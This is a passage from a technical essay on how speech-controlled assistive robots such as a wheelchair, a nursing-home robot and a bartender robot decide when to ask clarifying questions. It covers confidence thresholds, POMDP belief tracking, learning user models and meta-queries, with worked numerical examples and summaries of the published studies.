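If h is 0.2, an invented figure, asking about the ramp is worth 84 points instead of 90, still well above the 70 for acting. But one in five of the wrong commands that the wheelchair asks about still goes ahead, with the user's apparent consent. The threshold also falls slightly, from 0.983 to 0.979, so the robot asks less often even though its questions now protect people less. An open question avoids the problem because the user can't answer it with "yes", but the reply is harder to recognise.

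A question can also mislead people about what a robot is willing to do. *Enabling Morally Sensitive Robotic Clarification Requests* (2020) points out that robots commonly work out what a command refers to before they do any moral reasoning. If a child says "pour the bleach in the soup" and there are two pots on the stove, such a robot asks "Which pot?", which implies that it is willing to pour bleach into one of them. The robot should check whether the action is acceptable under any reading before it asks which reading is right.

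### When the numbers are wrong

The p in the formula has to be the probability that the robot heard the words correctly, the speaker was addressing it, and the speaker has the right to give it orders. If the wheelchair is 95% sure of each and the three are independent, p is 0.95³, or about 0.86, which is too low to act without asking, even for the harmless trip.

The score must also be calibrated, and the rule requires the most accurate calibration where it is hardest to check. The thresholds for the wrong room and the ramp are only 5 percentage points apart, which is less than the error that remained in Jia and Van hamme's worst group of scores after correction. To show with 95% confidence that commands scored at some level are wrong less than once in 60 times, a designer needs roughly 180 of them, all error-free. For an action with C = 5,000, the designer needs about 1,500, and few households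 will give that many dangerous commands.

Higher confidence thresholds for risky actions offer some protection against inaccurate scores. When Latif and colleagues simulated an overconfident recogniser, policies that ignored risk carried out wrong high-risk actions about 7% of the time, compared with at most 0.3% for calibrated or tuned policies that considered risk. But much of this protection came from asking. Even with accurate scores, the policy closest to the formula acted on fewer than 1% of high-risk requests without a question. A designer could get nearly the same result without a confidence score by requiring confirmation for every dangerous action.

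The designer also has to choose C, but a rough figure is often enough. At p = 0.95, with the same gain and penalty for asking as before, asking becomes the better choice once C passes 100, so the designer needs to know only whether a wrong trip does more harm than a right trip does good. A harder problem is that a single C averages over cases where the same wrong action can be trivial or serious, depending on what the user really said. Turning the heater on is a small mistake if the user asked for the lamp, and a larger one if the user wanted the heater off because the curtain was touching it.

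Some designers will be unable to put a collision and a few seconds of annoyance on one scale. Franc and colleagues describe two ways around this. The designer can limit the average loss among the cases the system accepts and have it accept as many as possible within that limit, or fix the share of cases it must accept and minimise the loss among them. They prove that both lead to the same kind of strategy as Chow's, a threshold on expected loss. The designer must still decide how serious each kind of error is, because if every error counts equally, a wheelchair can meet a limit of 1% wrong actions even if all its errors happen on the ramp.

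Finally, the question may fail because the user mumbles, answers vaguely or leaves. Latif and colleagues include a probability q that a question succeeds, and assume that the agent does nothing if it fails. If q is 0.8 and doing nothing carries no penalty, asking about the ramp is worth 0.8 × 100 − 10 = 70, the same as acting at p = 0.95. If doing nothing would leave the user stranded, asking is worth less than that, and acting becomes the better choice. This is a reason to give a robot with poor hearing a more reliable way to receive answers, such as a button.

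If a question gets no usable answer, the wheelchair stays where it is. But if the recogniser mishears the user's "no" as "yes", the wheelchair sets off in the wrong direction, apparently with the user's permission. The effect is the same when the user says "yes" out of habit, and the formula with h covers both cases.

The robot can guard against this by treating the reply as further evidence rather than as certain. Bohus and Rudnicky (2005), in *Constructing Accurate Beliefs in Spoken Dialog Systems*, trained a model to update the confidence score of the top hypothesis after the user responded to a confirmation. It clearly outperformed the heuristic rules that most systems used at the time. Suppose the wheelchair gives "coffee machine" a probability of 0.6, and the recogniser gets "yes" and "no" right nine times in ten. After it hears "yes", the probability rises to 0.54 / (0.54 + 0.04),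 or 0.931. That is just below the threshold for the harmless trip and far below the one for the ramp. The wheelchair would have to consider asking again, but a formula that assumes one question removes all doubt can't be used to calculate the value of a second.

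## How can a robot keep track of what the speaker probably wants?

To decide whether a second question is worth asking, a robot has to combine everything it has heard so far and look more than one step ahead. The usual mathematical tool for this is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. "Partially observable" means that the robot can't directly observe what the user wants and has to infer it from noisy evidence. "Markov" means that the present situation and the robot's next action are enough to predict what comes next, without a separate record of earlier events.

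*POMDP-based Statistical Spoken Dialogue Systems* (Young, Gašić and colleagues, 2013) traces the use of POMDPs in spoken dialogue back to *Spoken Dialogue Management Using Probabilistic Reasoning* (Roy, Pineau and Thrun, 2000). Roy, Pineau and Thrun were building a robot for nursing homes. Doshi and Roy later used the same kind of model for the wheelchair.

### What the model contains

Doshi and Roy define the wheelchair's model by these parts:

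- The states, s, are the places where the user might want to go.
- The actions, a, are the robot's questions and movements, along with doing nothing.
- The observations, o, are the keywords that the recogniser returns.
- The transition function, T(s′ | s, a), is the probability that the user wants s′ next, if they wanted s before and the robot did a.
- The observation function, Ω(o | s′, a), is the probability that the robot hears o, if the user wants s′ and the robot has just done a. The action matters because people say "yes" far more often after a yes-or-no question than after "Where would you like to go?"
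- The reward function, R(s, a), is the number of points the robot gains or loses by doing a when the user wants s.
- The discount factor, γ, lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much a point on the next turn is worth compared with a point now.

The belief, b(s), is the probability that the user wants s, given the conversation so far. After the robot does a and hears o, it calculates a new belief with Bayes' rule:

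b′(s′) = Ω(o | s′, a) × Σ T(s′ | s, a) b(s) / N

The sum over all states s accounts for the possibility that the speaker has changed their mind. Multiplying by Ω then raises the probability of wishes that would make the heard words likely, and dividing by N makes the new probabilities add up to one. The robot can forget everything except the belief, because its next action should be the same after any two conversations that lead to the same belief.

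### A dialogue worked by hand

Suppose that the wheelchair knows only two destinations, the copy machine and the coffee machine, and at first considers them equally likely. The user speaks, and the recogniser returns "copy". The wheelchair asks "Do you want the copy machine?" and hears "yes". With invented probabilities for the recogniser's errors, and a user who doesn't change their mind, the belief develops like this:

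| | Copy machine | Coffee machine |
|---|---|---|
| Belief at the start | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Probability of hearing "copy" | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Product | 0.35 | 0.10 |
| Belief after "copy" | 0.778 | 0.222 |
| Probability of hearing "yes" | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Product | 0.700 | 0.022 |
| Belief after "yes" | 0.969 | 0.031 |

If the right destination earns 100 points and the wrong one loses 500, as with the steep ramp, then driving to the copy machine is worth 0.778 × 100 − 0.222 × 500, or about −33 points, before the robot asks its question. After the speaker answers "yes," it is worth about 81.5 points.

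To decide whether to ask at all, the robot needs the value of a belief, V(b), which is the total reward it can expect from that point on if it always chooses well:

V(b) = max over a of [ R(b, a) + γ Σ P(o | b, a) V(b′) ]

Here R(b, a) is the average immediate reward of action a under the current belief b. For each thing the robot might hear next, the sum includes the value of the resulting belief, weighted by the probability of hearing that thing. V appears on both sides of this equation, known as the Bellman equation, so a computer starts from a rough guess and applies the equation repeatedly until the values settle.

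Suppose a question loses 10 points and there is no discount (γ = 1). At a belief of 0.778, the chance of hearing "yes" is 0.722, and the wheelchair would then drive, gaining 81.5 points on average. If it hears "no", the coffee machine becomes the more likely destination, at 0.72, but a trip there would lose 68 points on average, so the wheelchair stays put and scores 0. Asking is therefore worth 0.722 × 81.5 − 10, or about 49 points, which is better than staying put and much better than driving without asking.

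The same method gives the value of a second question. After the first "yes", driving is worth 81.5 points. A second "yes", which has a probability of 0.875, would raise the belief to 0.996 and the value of driving to 97.9. A "no" would cancel the first "yes" and return the belief to 0.778. If the wheelchair can ask as many questions as it likes, that belief is worth about 70 points, so asking again is worth 84.4, slightly more than driving. If it had to give up after a "no", asking again would be worth only 0.875 × 97.9 − 10, or about 76, and it should drive now. Driving is also better with a discount factor of 0.95, by 81.5 to about 79, even with unlimited questions.

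These calculations assume that the second answer is independent evidence. If the recogniser mishears the speaker the same way each time, a second "yes" adds less certainty than calculated.

The transition function made no difference here because the user's wish stayed the same. If users had a 5% chance of switching between the two machines on each turn, the belief of 0.778 would fall to 0.75 before the answer arrived. Doshi and Roy assume that people rarely change a request before the robot has fulfilled it. They also suggest adding the time of day to the state, since a user may tend to go to different places in the morning and afternoon.

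### The nursing-home robot

Roy and colleagues tried the idea on Florence Nightingale, or Flo, a prototype assistant that could tell the time, go through a patient's medication, look up television schedules and drive to the kitchen or bedroom. Its model had 13 states, 16 observations and 20 actions, half of which were questions. Correct responses earned the largest reward, questions carried a very small penalty, and unwanted movements carried the largest penalty.

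The robot Flo carried its own microphone, some distance from the speaker. In one recorded exchange, the user wanted Flo to go to the bedroom, but the recogniser returned "that that hello be". Flo asked the user to confirm the place, and the recogniser returned "the bedroom any i". The keyword "bedroom" was enough to shift Flo's belief about what the user wanted, and it drove to the bedroom.

The researchers compared this dialogue manager with a conventional planner, a Markov decision process (MDP), which treats the state of the dialogue as known. Over 100 simulated dialogues, the POMDP version scored an average of 230.7 points per dialogue and the conventional planner 49.7. The conventional planner's scores also varied more, with a standard deviation of 194 compared with 77. The simulator generated the users' wishes and the recogniser's errors from the same model that the planners used, so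 the comparison shows how much tracking uncertainty helps when the robot's probabilities are exactly right.

Three people then talked to the real robot. Each used both planners, in random order and without knowing which was which, and marked every response as correct, acceptable or wrong.

| | Errors per request, POMDP | Errors per request, MDP | Time per request, POMDP | Time per request, MDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
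| User 1 | 0.10 | 0.55 | 1.90 | 2.00 |
| User 2 | 0.10 | 0.83 | 2.50 | 1.86 |
| User 3 | 0.18 | 0.36 | 1.63 | 1.42 |

The recogniser had the most trouble with user 2. For this user, the POMDP planner took about a third longer per request than the other planner but made far fewer errors. The recogniser understood user 3 well, and there the two planners earned similar rewards. Nobody adjusted the robot between users. The same policy asks more questions when the recogniser returns conflicting or meaningless words, because no request is then clearly the most likely. If the recogniser consistently turned one valid keyword into another, the robot would assign a high probability to the wrong request and wouldn't ask the extra questions.

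Roy and colleagues call the user test preliminary and don't consider it a rigorous demonstration. They also found Flo too cautious and suggested that the robot should lose more points for each further question it asks in a conversation.

### Adding the recogniser's confidence

Flo's model used the recognised keywords but not the recogniser's confidence in them. Other researchers had sorted confidence scores into a few levels, such as high, medium and low, but had no principled way to choose the boundaries. In *Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes with Continuous Observations for Dialogue Management*, Williams, Poupart and Young instead made the exact score part of the observation.

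An observation then has two parts, the recognised words h and their score c. It would take an enormous number of recordings to learn how scores are distributed for every possible combination of wish and words. Williams and colleagues therefore assumed just two distributions of scores, one for correct recognitions and one for incorrect ones. If u is what the user really said, then

P(h, c | u) = P(h | u) × p_correct(c) when h matches u

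P(h, c | u) = P(h | u) × p_incorrect(c) when it doesn't

Suppose, for simplicity, that scores are either high or low, and that 80% of correct recognitions score high but only 30% of incorrect ones do. If the recogniser returns "copy" with a high score, the products are 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.28 for the copy machine and 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.03 for the coffee machine, so the wheelchair's belief that the speaker wants the copy machine rises from 0.5 to 0.90. If it returns the same word with a low score, both products are 0.07 and the belief stays at 0.5.

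Williams and colleagues tested the method on a simulated traveller buying a ticket between two of three cities. The POMDP earned more reward than an MDP with two confidence levels at every recognition error rate from 0 to 65%. They varied how informative the confidence scores were at error rates up to 50%, and more informative scores helped most at 50%. Taking future scores into account when planning made little difference compared with using scores only to update the system's belief, possibly because the dialogues were short.

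They also wrote three dialogue managers by hand and let each choose its next step based on the belief instead of a fixed flow chart. This improved the results in nearly all cases. A designer can therefore keep handwritten questions and actions and still get some of the benefit of a POMDP by tracking beliefs.

### A bartender that asks about lemonade

In 2014, Keizer, Foster and colleagues took roughly that approach in *Handling uncertain input in multi-user human-robot interaction*, with a robot that served coke, blue lemonade and green lemonade. The robot kept a probability for each drink a customer might have ordered, but used handwritten rules to choose its actions. It accepted an order if the likeliest drink had a confidence of at least 0.65, or at least 0.40 with little spread among the alternatives. Otherwise it asked for confirmation or offered the top two drinks.

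In one exchange, a customer wanted blue lemonade, but the robot heard only "lemonade". Blue and green each scored 0.37, so the robot asked which one the customer had said. The first answer raised blue to 0.57, which was still too low, and a second answer raised it to 0.66. The robot then served the right drink. The older version accepted any order that scored above 0.30 and never asked for clarification, so it would have picked one of the two lemonades at random.

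The researchers compared the versions in a test with 24 people, mostly men, from university departments outside the robotics group. Each person used each version twice, alongside a second customer who was working with the researchers, and each visit involved two drinks.

| | Thresholds only | Belief tracking and questions | Difference statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drinks served, out of 2 | 1.96 | 1.72 | yes |
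| Seconds until the first drink | 49.6 | 71.3 | yes |
| Overall rating, from 1 to 6 | 4.4 | 3.7 | yes |
| Share of served drinks reported as correct | 0.92 | 0.97 | no |

Keizer and colleagues conclude that their results suggest fewer wrong drinks with belief tracking, but the evidence is weak. The system logs didn't record whether each drink was correct, so the comparison relies on customers' questionnaire answers about what they ordered and received, and the difference could easily be chance. The cautious robot was clearly slower, served less and pleased people less. Sometimes its confidence never rose high enough for it to serve a drink, and the customer lost patience.

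If the reported shares are accurate, the older version served roughly 1.80 right drinks and 0.16 wrong ones per visit, while the cautious version served 1.67 and 0.05. Ignoring the extra time, the cautious version is better if a wrong drink does more than about 1.3 times as much harm as a right drink does good. A wrong drink in a bar may not do that much harm, but for the wheelchair on the ramp, a wrong action does five times as much harm as a right one does good.

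The study also can't separate the effects of tracking beliefs and asking questions, because the older robot did neither. A threshold system that asked "Did you say coke?" whenever the score was low might have done as well. The researchers set the thresholds by trial and error and describe them as somewhat arbitrary, so other settings could have favoured the cautious version.

### People whom recognisers often misunderstand

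*Probabilistic Dialogue Modeling for Speech-Enabled Assistive Technology* (Li, Glass and colleagues, 2013) compared a POMDP with a threshold system that did ask questions. The study involved seven wheelchair users living in a Boston care home for people with multiple sclerosis and similar conditions, which can make speech weak, slow or slurred. The system answered questions about the time, weather, menus and activities, and made phone calls, but it didn't drive anything.

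The recogniser got the residents' intent wrong in 21% of test utterances on average, and in 57% for one resident. Each resident attempted 20 tasks with both dialogue managers, in random order. The threshold system acted if its confidence was at least 0.75. Otherwise, it discarded what it had just heard and asked the user to repeat it. The POMDP updated its belief after every utterance and asked for confirmation when no wish was likely enough.

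Residents completed an average of 17.4 tasks within a minute using the POMDP and 13.1 using the threshold (p = 0.02). No resident did worse with the POMDP. Seven students without speech impairments completed all 20 tasks with both systems.

The gain came mostly from memory. Suppose the wheelchair hears "copy" three times, each time with a score too low for a threshold system to accept. With the probabilities from the worked dialogue, and without using the scores further, the belief rises from 0.5 to 0.778, then to 0.925 and 0.977. A system without memory gains nothing from the second and third attempts. Li and colleagues point out that memory can also do harm, because probability can build up for a wrong wish, and the user then has to speak several more times to correct it.

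The researchers report that the POMDP saved the most time for the people who were slowest with the threshold system. Its benefit was less clearly linked to recognition errors. The resident with errors in 57% of utterances completed 19 tasks with the POMDP and 18 with the threshold, while two residents with error rates below 10% completed seven and eight more tasks with the POMDP. Perhaps the recogniser identified those two residents' words correctly but gave them scores below the threshold of 0.75, so the system kept asking them to repeat themselves. A lower threshold might also have helped them, but the researchers tested only one threshold because 40 dialogues were already tiring for some residents.

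This seven-person study is decent evidence that belief tracking helps such users get things done. It provides little evidence about safety, because the researchers measured completed tasks and time but didn't report how often either system did something the user hadn't asked for, such as phoning someone.

A larger test with the public also favoured POMDPs when recognition was poor. In 2010, people in Pittsburgh who phoned for bus times outside office hours reached one of several competing dialogue systems. Young and colleagues report that the established hand-coded system did slightly better when the recogniser made few errors, but that two POMDP systems, which took much less time to build, did better when it made many.

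### The expense of planning

The usual objection to POMDPs is that realistic ones can't be solved exactly. Even a two-action plan for Flo specifies a first action and a follow-up for each of the 16 things the robot might hear. With 20 actions to choose from at each of these 17 points, there are 20¹⁷ such plans, or about 10²². A third step multiplies the number again. Exact methods discard most plans without examining them individually, but Roy and colleagues still couldn't solve the 13-state model. A smaller 7-state version took 729 seconds on their computer, compared with 1.6 milliseconds for the conventional planner.

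Faster computers help only a little against growth of this kind, so researchers simplify the problem. Doshi and Roy calculate the value function only at a small set of sample beliefs. Flo's planner reduces each belief to the most likely wish and a single measure of doubt, the entropy:

H = −Σ b(s) log₂ b(s)

In the worked dialogue, the entropy falls from 1 at the start to 0.76 after "copy" and 0.20 after "yes". Solving the 7-state problem with this shortcut took 0.7 seconds, but the exact solution earned more reward. The shortcut also discards the identity of the second most likely wish, which can matter for safety. If the most likely wish is "turn the heater on", the second could be "turn the lamp on" or "turn the heater off", and the two beliefs can have the same entropy.

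Li and colleagues used an approximation called QMDP, which values each action as if all uncertainty will disappear after the next step. With the wheelchair's rewards and no discount, any question would be worth 100 − 10 = 90 points, and the wheelchair would drive only when its belief exceeded 0.983, the same as the one-step threshold for the ramp. Their system therefore combined a simple decision rule with a belief based on the whole conversation, which was enough to help the residents.

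The number of possible wishes is another obstacle. According to Young and colleagues, even a moderately sized dialogue system can have more than 10¹⁰ states. In *The Hidden Information State Approach to Dialog Management*, Young, Schatzmann and colleagues group together wishes that the conversation hasn't yet distinguished. A robot that can fetch any of a thousand objects could start with all of them in one group and split off the cups when it first hears "cup". A wheelchair with ten destinations hardly needs this grouping. In either case, the designer can do the planning in advance, so the robot only has to update its belief and look up an action during a conversation.

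### Where the probabilities come from

A POMDP also needs numbers for how often each error occurs, how people answer questions and how bad each mistake is. Williams (2010), in *A case study of applying decision theory in the real world*, recalls that researchers had confirmed the benefits of POMDPs on toy systems but ran into problems when they applied the method directly to real ones.

Roy and colleagues set Flo's numbers by hand and found the policy extremely sensitive to them. Li and colleagues estimated theirs from 2,701 recorded utterances by volunteers in their laboratory and at the care home. The system had 62 possible wishes, so there were only about 44 utterances for each. A recognition error that occurs once in 100 utterances would be missing from nearly two-thirds of samples that size.

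Suppose the wheelchair's sample contains no case in which someone said "copy" and the recogniser returned "coffee". A designer who used the raw counts would give that error a probability of zero. The first time it happened, the belief in the copy machine would drop to zero, and no number of later "yes" answers could raise it, because each update multiplies the old belief. Adding a small count to every possible error prevents this, though the size of that count is again a guess.

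Designers can also let a system practise on simulated users, which can keep talking to it indefinitely. Young and colleagues caution that simulated users may behave differently from real ones. But learning the rewards from real people is also hard, because when a system asks whether it gave them everything they wanted, many say "yes" to be polite and others say "no" because they expected something impossible.

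The belief is more sensitive to errors in some of the assumed probabilities than in others. In the worked dialogue, if the recogniser really returns "copy" for 40% of requests for the coffee machine, not 20%, the belief after the "yes" should be 0.940 instead of 0.969, and the trip is worth 64 points instead of 81.5. If, instead, the wheelchair hears "yes" half the time when it proposes the wrong machine, not one time in ten, the belief should be only 0.863, and the trip is worth 18 points. With a discount factor of 0.95, the wheelchair would still calculate 0.969 and set off, and the conversation would not reveal the mistake before the wheelchair arrived.

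## What if the robot's model of the speaker is wrong?

Doshi and Roy built a simulation around errors of this kind. A simulated wheelchair serves five destinations and updates its belief correctly after everything it hears, but it starts with the wrong numbers:

| | Wheelchair's starting estimate | Truth |
|---|---|---|
| Right keyword after an open question | 70% | 50% |
| Right keyword after a confirmation | 90% | 70% |
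| Points for the right destination | 100 | 100 |
| Points for a wrong destination | −50 | −500 |
| Points for an open question | −1 | −10 |
| Points for confirming the right place | −1 | −1 |
| Points for confirming a wrong place | −10 | −2 |

The wheelchair's model assumes that the speech recogniser is more accurate than it is and that a wrong trip does only a tenth of the harm it really does. It also overestimates how much this user minds a mistaken confirmation, which makes the wheelchair less likely to check.

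Suppose it asks where the user wants to go, hears "coffee", asks "Do you want the coffee machine?" and hears "yes". If all five places were equally likely at first and recognition errors fall evenly on the alternatives, the wheelchair calculates a belief of 0.955 in the coffee machine. With the recogniser's true accuracy, the belief should be 0.70. The average value of driving off depends on both the belief and the penalty:

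| | Wrong trip loses 50 | Wrong trip loses 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Belief of 0.955 | 93 | 73 |
| Belief of 0.70 | 55 | −80 |

The wheelchair estimates that the trip is worth 93 points, which is more than it expects from asking again with a discount factor of 0.95. The trip actually loses 80 points on average. With only one of the two errors, the trip's average value would still have been positive.

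### Treating the numbers as unknown

Doshi and Roy's remedy is a model-uncertainty POMDP, in which the hidden state the robot has to infer includes both what the user wants and the transition, observation and reward functions that describe this user and this recogniser. The designer supplies a prior, which gives a probability to each possible set of values for these functions, and the wheelchair updates it with experience. The lists of destinations, actions and keywords stay fixed.

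Rewards have no natural scale, so the designer also fixes two of them, the gain for driving to the right place and the small penalty for asking the user to confirm the right place. The wheelchair then only has to learn the other rewards relative to those two.

For the probabilities, Doshi and Roy use a Dirichlet distribution, which says how plausible each possible list of probabilities p₁ … pₘ is:

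P(p₁ … pₘ) ∝ p₁^(α₁ − 1) × … × pₘ^(αₘ − 1)

The α values behave like counts of what the robot has heard, and the average estimate of each probability is its share of the total:

E[pᵢ] = αᵢ / (α₁ + … + αₘ)

Here is an invented example for a user who wants the coffee machine:

| The recogniser returns | "coffee" | "copy" | something else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designer's starting counts | 7 | 2 | 1 |
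| Starting estimate | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Results of ten more requests | 3 | 6 | 1 |
| New counts | 10 | 8 | 2 |
| New estimate | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 |

A designer who was more confident in the starting estimate could enter 70, 20 and 10. The same ten requests would then move the estimate for "copy" only from 0.20 to 0.24.

To add a count in the right place, the wheelchair has to know what the user wanted. It can't observe this, so it waits until the conversation is over and infers it from the exchange. If it heard "printer", asked about the printer and got a "yes", it can add one to the count for "printer". After a "no", either this user doesn't say "printer" for that place or the recogniser tends to return the word by mistake. In *Learning User Models with Limited Reinforcement*, a companion paper about the same wheelchair, Doshi and Roy note that this procedure finds only a local optimum.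 It can settle on numbers that fit the conversations better than any similar numbers, though quite different ones might fit better still.

### Learning by making mistakes

The simplest way to use these estimates is passive learning. The wheelchair plans with the average value of each number and acts, and the user gives it a numerical score after every action. Doshi and Roy prove that if the robot could learn nothing more, the best policy for the averages would also be the best policy under uncertainty.

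In simulation, the passive learner improved over 60 dialogues and outperformed a wheelchair that kept its starting estimates. The learner received the user's true goal after each dialogue, but it did only slightly worse without this information. Replanning until the values settled took 136 seconds per update on average. Doing more planning only when the estimates had become much more certain took as little as 19 seconds and worked about as well. The wheelchair could do this planning while it drove.

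*Efficient Model Learning for Dialog Management* (Doshi and Roy, 2007) also describes a version of the real wheelchair that learned from its user. Its designer hadn't specified what "elevator" meant. A user asked for the elevator and then explained that they meant the one in the Gates Tower, and the wheelchair learned to respond to "elevator" by asking whether the user wanted the Gates Tower. In a trial of about 40 dialogues with one user, the learning version generally scored higher than a version that didn't learn, and made one serious mistake.

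A passive learner learns the size of a penalty only by incurring it. To discover that a wrong trip loses 500 points and not 50, the wheelchair has to take someone to the wrong place. If it overestimates a penalty, it may never correct the estimate. Suppose a confirmation loses 5 points, and an open question loses 2 but has an average estimate of 10. The wheelchair always confirms, so it never receives a score for an open question, and the estimate stays at 10. In a 2007 simulation, a badly initialised learner of this type had a median reward of 26.5 points after 120 trials. A well-initialised one reached 85, and a planner that considered the whole range of possible rewards reached 86.

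That last planner also did well with a pessimistic prior, which put most of the probability on severe penalties. During learning, it performed about as well as if it had known the user's preferences from the start. This precaution has little downside for a robot, because being too cautious at first only means asking a few extra questions. A pessimistic prior would be less suitable for a passive learner, which might stay too cautious forever.

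People also find it hard to give scores. In small tests in their laboratory, Doshi and Roy struggled to explain which numbers would produce the behaviour a user wanted, and the scoring was tedious.

### Asking what to do

A meta-query replaces the score with a question about the robot's next action. In 2007, Doshi and Roy phrased these questions as hypotheticals, such as whether the wheelchair should still confirm a destination when it is 90% certain. The answer reveals something about the user's preferences without a wrong trip. By the formula for a single question, with a gain of 100 points for the right destination and a penalty of 20 for asking, confirming at 90% makes sense only if

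0.1 × (100 + C) > 20

so a user who says "yes" must lose more than 100 points from a wrong trip. The wheelchair can discard every set of rewards in which C is smaller.

Hypothetical questions can have awkward results. One user agreed that the wheelchair should list options when it didn't know the destination. When it suggested the right office, the user answered "No, I mean yes", which the dialogue manager couldn't interpret. The wheelchair then suggested three wrong places before suggesting the right one again.

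This early version considered only four kinds of user, one for each combination of a high or low penalty for a wrong trip and a high or low penalty for a wrong confirmation. In simulations with a user who strongly disliked mistakes, meta-queries hardly changed the typical reward but prevented many of the very bad dialogues. However, standard solvers could not handle the problem with 48 kinds of user.

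The 2008 version ties the question to the present situation. If the wheelchair is fairly sure, it says "I think you definitely want me to go to the printer" and asks whether to go. If it is less sure, it says the user possibly wants this and asks the same question. A cautious user may say "yes" to the first and "no" to the second. After a "no", the wheelchair can ask whether it should confirm the destination first. Doshi and Roy concede that the user can't know exactly how uncertain the wheelchair is, so the advice may not fit its actual belief.

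### Finding the least risky action

To decide when a meta-query is worth asking, the wheelchair compares a sample of complete models, each with its own probabilities and rewards:

1. It draws the models from the current distribution.
2. It solves each model as an ordinary POMDP. This gives the value Qᵢ(bᵢ, a) of every action a under model i.
3. During the dialogue, it updates a separate belief bᵢ for each model.
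4. It calculates the Bayes risk of each action, which is the expected loss across the models.
5. It takes the least risky action, or asks a meta-query if even that action is too risky.
6. From time to time it draws new models from the updated distribution and keeps those whose policies agree with the user's earlier answers.

The Bayes risk is

BR(a) = Σ wᵢ [ Qᵢ(bᵢ, a) − Qᵢ(bᵢ, aᵢ*) ]

where wᵢ is the weight of model i and aᵢ* is the best action according to that model. The signs are easy to misread. The difference in brackets is zero if a is the best action and negative if it isn't, so BR(a) is never positive. The least risky action is therefore the one with the largest value, the one closest to zero. If ξ is the penalty for a meta-query, the wheelchair asks one when the largest BR(a) is below −ξ.

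Take three equally likely models and two actions, with invented losses:

| | Drive | Confirm |
|---|---|---|
| Good recogniser, relaxed user | 0 | −3 |
| Fair recogniser, average user | −20 | 0 |
| Poor recogniser, strict user | −140 | 0 |
| Bayes risk | −53.3 | −1 |

With ξ = 5, the wheelchair confirms the destination without a meta-query. Suppose the relaxed user hates needless questions, so that confirming loses 30 points in the first row. The risk of confirming becomes −10. Both actions now have risks below −5, so the wheelchair asks the user what to do.

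An earlier algorithm, Medusa, also sampled models but picked actions at random in proportion to the models' weights. In this example it would drive off one time in three. In Doshi and Roy's simulations, choosing by Bayes risk avoided many of the losses caused by choosing at random. When the rewards were also unknown, passive learning improved the results somewhat, but only the version with meta-queries performed well from the start.

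The calculation covers only the risks that appear in the sampled models. Doshi and Roy found that fifteen models were enough for the wheelchair in practice. But if 5% of the prior describes a user for whom some action is disastrous, there is a 46% chance that none of fifteen independently drawn models includes that user. The calculation can also underestimate risk when one model has nearly all the weight, because the others then barely affect the result. This is partly why the researchers draw new models.

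### Fifty-seven requests

Four people each tried the full system for 20 to 25 minutes, completing 12 to 15 interactions. Its model had 10 states, 38 observations and 21 actions. In the initial prior, each state had one strongly associated keyword, such as "printer" for the printer, and the other keywords were equally likely in every state.

The system completed all 57 interactions and never tried to drive anyone to a wrong place. It asked meta-queries in 79% of dialogues in the first half of the interactions and in 48% in the second half. It also asked fewer as users repeated a destination:

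| Request for the same place | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogues | 29 | 15 | 8 |
| Dialogues with a meta-query | 22 | 11 | 2 |
| Share | 76% | 73% | 25% |

The drop between the second and third requests is statistically significant at the 5% level, although the last figure comes from just eight dialogues.

In one of these conversations, the recogniser kept confusing "coffee" with "copy". The user asked for tea from the kitchen, but the wheelchair had no associations for "tea" or "kitchen" and asked again how it could help. The user explained that the tea was in the kitchen near the coffee machine, and the recogniser returned "copy". When the user then said "Go to the kitchen", the wheelchair said it was confused and asked which action to take. The user chose "confirm the coffee machine area". The wheelchair did so, asked several more questions, confirmed the place again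 and set off.

Later the same user asked for the kitchen again. The recogniser returned a mixture of "nick" and "kitchen", so the wheelchair asked the user to repeat the request. The user said they wanted some coffee, and the recogniser again returned "copy". The wheelchair straight away asked whether the user wanted the coffee machine area, and went there when the user said yes.

The earlier example of Dirichlet counts shows how this can happen. After the ten extra requests, the recogniser returns "copy" for an estimated 40% of requests for the coffee machine. If it does so for 70% of requests for the copy machine, "copy" alone still favours the copy machine, by 0.64 to 0.36. But suppose the wheelchair has also learned that "kitchen" is three times as likely when the user wants the coffee machine. Hearing both words then gives

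0.4 × 3 / (0.4 × 3 + 0.7) = 0.63

for the coffee machine. A wheelchair that had kept the starting estimate of 20% would give it only 0.46 and would propose the copy machine first.

The method also let the wheelchair learn new words. When a user asked for the forecast, a word the wheelchair had not yet linked to any action, it asked what to do, and the user selected the weather display in a pop-up window. The next time, it asked the user to confirm that they wanted the weather.

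The wheelchair made no wrong trips, which is encouraging but weak evidence. A wheelchair that chose a wrong place for one request in twenty would have about a 5% chance of getting through 57 independent requests without an error. Doshi and Roy say that the trials were too small for strong conclusions, and that they couldn't separate the effects of learning from those of the system's novelty, because new users tried unusual words and many different places.

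The test also had no control group. An ordinary POMDP with a severe penalty for wrong trips, or a wheelchair that always confirmed the destination, might have done as well. In 35 of the 52 dialogues counted by destination, the wheelchair used a meta-query, asking the user what it should do. When the user replied in a pop-up window, the answer bypassed the recogniser. The test therefore gives little evidence of what would happen if the recogniser misheard the answer to a meta-query. It also covered only the choice of destination, because the researchers left out navigation.

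Finding models that agreed with the user's answers took more computation than any other part of the method. In each answer, the user indicates what the wheelchair should do, but many combinations of probabilities and rewards lead to the same action. The program therefore has to propose a complete model, solve it and check its policy against every earlier answer. Doshi and Roy concluded that more complex dialogues would need a better way to search for models.

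### Allowing for bad advice

If the wheelchair rejects every model that conflicts with an answer, one misheard or careless reply can eliminate the correct model. Doshi-Velez, Pineau and Roy (2012), in *Reinforcement learning with limited reinforcement*, therefore lower a conflicting model's weight instead of removing it. In their experiments, they assumed that the adviser would be wrong 30% of the time, so each answer multiplies the odds of a model that agrees with it over one that doesn't by 0.7 / 0.3, or about 2.3.

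They call the questions policy queries and prove that the robot will ask only finitely many. It asks only when the sampled models recommend different actions, so each reliable answer is evidence against at least one of them. Differences between models stop mattering once they are worth less than a threshold, ξ. The proof gives no useful estimate of how many questions a person would have to answer.

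They also derive a lower bound on the total reward. If the estimate of the risk fails with probability δ at each step, and R_min is the worst possible reward, then

V′ > η [ V* − ξ / (1 − γ) ] + (1 − η) R_min / (1 − γ)

η = (1 − δ)(1 − γ) / (1 − γ(1 − δ))

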